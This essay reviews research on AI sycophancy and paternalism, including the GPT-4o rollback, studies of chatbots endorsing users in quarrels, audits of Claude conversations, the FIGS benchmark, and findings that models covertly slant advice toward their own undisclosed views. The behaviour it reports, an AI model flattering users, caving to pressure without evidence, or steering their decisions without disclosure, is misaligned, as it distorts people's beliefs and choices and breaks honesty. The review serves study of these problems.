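In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version.

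Someone told that their poor business plan is brilliant gets the pleasure of having a good plan without having one. This is mild wireheading, again through false belief. It failed on the many users who noticed the flattery and complained. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a 2026 paper by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, observes that users objected when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it turned cold.

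### What users reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 models of GPT-4o's generation with advice from people. On general questions, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

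Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how such replies affect the people who read them. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a quarrel they had had and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those whose behaviour was endorsed were about one point more convinced that they were right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

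In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to how far it swayed them. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest".

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Nobody established who was right in the 800 real quarrels, so some people may have been right to become more confident. In the imagined disputes, where a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, the effects were larger. It would be wrong to call all of this wireheading, but the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a reader who is pleased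 with advice usually assumes that it took the other side into account.

*Who's in Charge?* looks for similar effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and graded the conversations. They judged whether each one could distort the person's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion, and whether the person was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

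Most of these figures describe risk, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently come to believe something false, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted ("it wasn't me"). The true rates are probably higher, since few people who regret a message tell the chatbot.

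In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which someone had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which someone had acted against their own values got far fewer. Users seem to rate harmful conversations poorly only when they notice the harm.

The satisfied believers are the closest match to wireheading in this research. Their approval would normally indicate that Claude had helped them understand something, and most of them went on believing. The people who regretted their messages had relied on Claude for something they would rather have done themselves. Their case doesn't fit wireheading, because their satisfaction didn't last, or paternalism, because they had asked Claude what to write.

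People don't always prefer agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. If someone who puts family first is offered a promotion, one adviser might say to turn it down for the family's sake, another to turn it down for the sake of their career, and a third to take it because the money would help the family. People most often chose the third kind, which shared their values but recommended the opposite choice (40% of selections).

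The dilemmas were invented, and "opposite" meant opposite to what the questionnaire predicted, so some participants may have agreed with the advice. Still, people may be more open to a challenge about a decision they haven't made yet than about how they behaved in a quarrel. Participants were also wary of handing over control. When Park and colleagues asked which adviser they would use for a new task, 12% chose none for a consultation, and 38% chose none to act on their behalf.

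### Ratings may not be the main cause

If users reward flattery, training on their preferences could explain it. *Who's in Charge?* includes a test of this. Anthropic's preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and helps to train Claude, scored up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit problematic replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't much change the share that took over the user's judgement. So the preference model didn't encourage such replies the way raw user ratings might, but it didn't discourage them either.

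Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for sycophancy at earlier stages of training. Developers usually train a model first on large amounts of text, then on example conversations, and then on preferences between replies. Yang and colleagues took three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage, and ran three sycophancy tests on every version. After training on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

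The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ordinary preference training is milder than rewarding a model directly for thumbs-up from its own users. But if the result holds for larger models, much of their flattery comes from imitating agreeable replies in their training examples. This can happen even when the objective doesn't reward pleasing people, so removing the incentive to influence people from the objective would not remove that flattery.

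### Telling a model to put accuracy first

A developer worried about flattery could instruct the model to be accurate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests what else that instruction changes. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios, each a conversation in which a simulated user sends five messages and the model replies to each. In the running example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline and wants help drafting a complaint. The team lead suspects that the delay was deliberate, but nothing so far shows that it was.

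Another language model grades the conversations on two scales. The sycophancy scale measures whether the tested model's judgements follow the evidence. A model fails if it starts calling the delay deliberate merely because the team lead insists. The other scale, "calibrated validation", measures whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately, and leaves the user's decisions to the user. A model fails if it corrects the draft but ignores the frustration, calls the team lead "traumatized", or refuses further help unless the team lead sends the complaint. The first scale has 390 scenarios and the second has 110.

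With an ordinary prompt, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. One overgenerous clause is enough to fail, but about a third of the failures were more serious than that. The most common fault was giving in to pressure without new evidence. 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of the first reply alone would have found few of them.

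Pulipaka and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy, and, on four of the models, another that asked for accuracy and warmth together. The results for two of the models show the pattern:

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Acknowledgement failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or lower |
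| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models. It also raised acknowledgement failures in all eight, and the increase was statistically significant in five. About half of the new failures were serious, such as replies that could have been written to anybody. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic and coldest model before the prompt, and its acknowledgement failures rose from 26.4% to 40.0%.

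The combined prompt avoided most of this drawback. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more on all four models, though by less than the accuracy prompt did, and acknowledgement failures stayed at or below their original level. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the prompt with their own scoring rules in mind and adjusted it by hand to score well, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result is good evidence that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming cold.

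Pulipaka and colleagues call the effect of the accuracy prompt the "paternalism trap", but they mostly found coldness. A doctor who delivers a diagnosis without a kind word may be a bad doctor, but she hasn't taken any decision away from the patient. The accuracy prompt made models ignore what the user had shared in 20% of conversations on average, up from 5%, and misdescribe it in 15%, up from 2%. The failure closest to paternalism, breaking the rule that the model must respect the user's choices, occurred in at most three conversations per run.

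That low number is mildly reassuring about how models behave in conversation, because the scenarios for that rule were designed to give them a real chance to break it. It is weak evidence about assistants that act, since FIGS has no tasks in which a model controls a booking or a payment. Those are the cases where refusing, delaying or quietly substituting another goal would restrict someone most.

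### Steering people without telling them

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying paternalism in *Advising or Convincing?*. They gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on subjects from student debt to software design, and made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, or to help a user who was leaning one way or the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where +4 meant strongly backing the side the tested model had chosen earlier.

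Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when the user leans away from it. Pradhan and colleagues calculate two quantities:

*m* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*)/2.

The value *m* measures the influence of the model's own side, and *d* measures the influence of the user's. A model that always backs the user scores 4 and −4, so *m* is 0 and *d* is 4. A model that backs its own side whatever the user thinks scores 4 both times, so *m* is 4 and *d* is 0.

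All six models argued for an assigned side almost perfectly, with an average *d* of 3.87 and *m* close to zero. They differed widely when a user wanted help thinking a question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, since every model could set aside its own position on request.

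Across all the models tested, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user disagreed with the model's earlier choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model never mentioned that it had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok 4.6 did so in 1%.

We should expect some of that gap, because even a fair adviser will find more faults in the option they would reject. But a fair adviser would usually disclose their preference, so the other person can allow for it. Without that disclosure, someone leaning towards one option may mistake a slanted list of its drawbacks for a neutral one.

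Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three open models. On policy questions, a simple classifier using Ministral's internal activity identified the side the model itself would choose with 88% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline, even though the model's replies almost always followed the user. Artificially pushing that activity toward the other side reversed the advice in two of the three models. So a model can internally favor a side without showing it in its replies, and in some models this affects the advice.

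Whether this is paternalism depends on the definition. Dworkin's definition requires interference for the person's own good, and the experiment doesn't show that the models slanted their advice for that reason. Users who ask for advice have also agreed to some influence, but not to influence they don't know about, which makes this more like the assistant that quietly moves Tom's climb down the search results. The useful test in that case was whether Tom would reject the influence if he learned of it, and Pradhan and colleagues didn't ask users that.

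### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Both documents reject flattery and paternalism, but they start from different principles. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it resembles value learning. The model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

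Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on the user's long-term well-being. It treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging unhealthy patterns as harmful, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, it tells Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. Under that rule, Claude should warn Tom about his winter climb and then book it.

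The constitution also says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can just write code for someone who has no wish to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve their own skills might not endorse that reliance. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring that they have other people to turn to. This test makes modest use of idealised preferences, and it works well when the person's values are fairly settled. It is less help with the soothed Alice, who might approve of the arrangement even after calm reflection.

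Commercial pressure could undermine either set of rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) refers to the company's commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That is the right aim, but outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's intentions, and someone has to decide which time on the site is beneficial. A lonely man who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every evening might say that all of that time benefits him.

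Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. Developers can use these documents to generate training examples, but the models learn from much else too. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in more than a quarter of the FIGS scenarios, although OpenAI already told its models not to be. Pulipaka and colleagues ran their tests before the October revision, so their results can't show whether the revision helped.

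### Training for well-being instead of approval

Some researchers want developers to change what they train for. Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the truth. Raters who judge each reply separately would not penalise it.

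One proposal uses three kinds of training signal, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. The first is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is a prediction, by a model trained for the purpose, of how a conversation will turn out given part of it. The third comes from following up with people days or weeks later, and favours conversations that left them with less regret or more clarity. The assistant would also watch for patterns such as growing distress or repeated requests for reassurance, and could point them out and ask whether the user wanted a different kind of help.

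Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose the assistant's role, see a short reason whenever it pushes back, and be able to overrule it or switch the mode off. The roles are a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks with the user, and a coach that challenges them. Someone who has chosen the coach has consented to being challenged, which removes much of the objection. *Positive Alignment* similarly distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. It accepts that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions.

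Consent of this kind has limits. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people's choice of mode. "Coach" sounds more admirable than "concierge", and whichever comes first in the menu will probably get more users. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to switch the mode on. A man who believes that Claude has confirmed a conspiracy against him has no reason to ask for a coach, and if he already has one, he can switch it off the first time it challenges his belief. Making the mode harder to leave would protect him better but would also be more paternalistic. A waiting period he agreed to in advance, as in Alice's contract, might be a reasonable compromise.

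The choice of measurements is a deeper problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest evaluating the mode with established questionnaires on life satisfaction, and using measures such as reduced regret as possible training signals. Both still depend on what the person later reports. Alice's assistant, which soothed her until she stopped worrying, would score well on both for as long as she stayed healthy. Rewarding an assistant for how people feel weeks afterwards can also give it an incentive to change what they regret. Anderson and colleagues want training to put explicit limits on manipulation, and their approach would need those limits even more than training on single replies does.

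*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes to address this by giving AI systems a richer description of what people value, including the reasons behind it. A plain list of preferences can't distinguish a craving from a commitment, because both appear as one option ranked above another. A system that also recorded why someone cares about their health might learn that they want energy to enjoy life and have little interest in living as long as possible. It would then have grounds to distrust Alice's sudden calm about her test results, since none of her reasons for caring had changed. The paper describes such models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.
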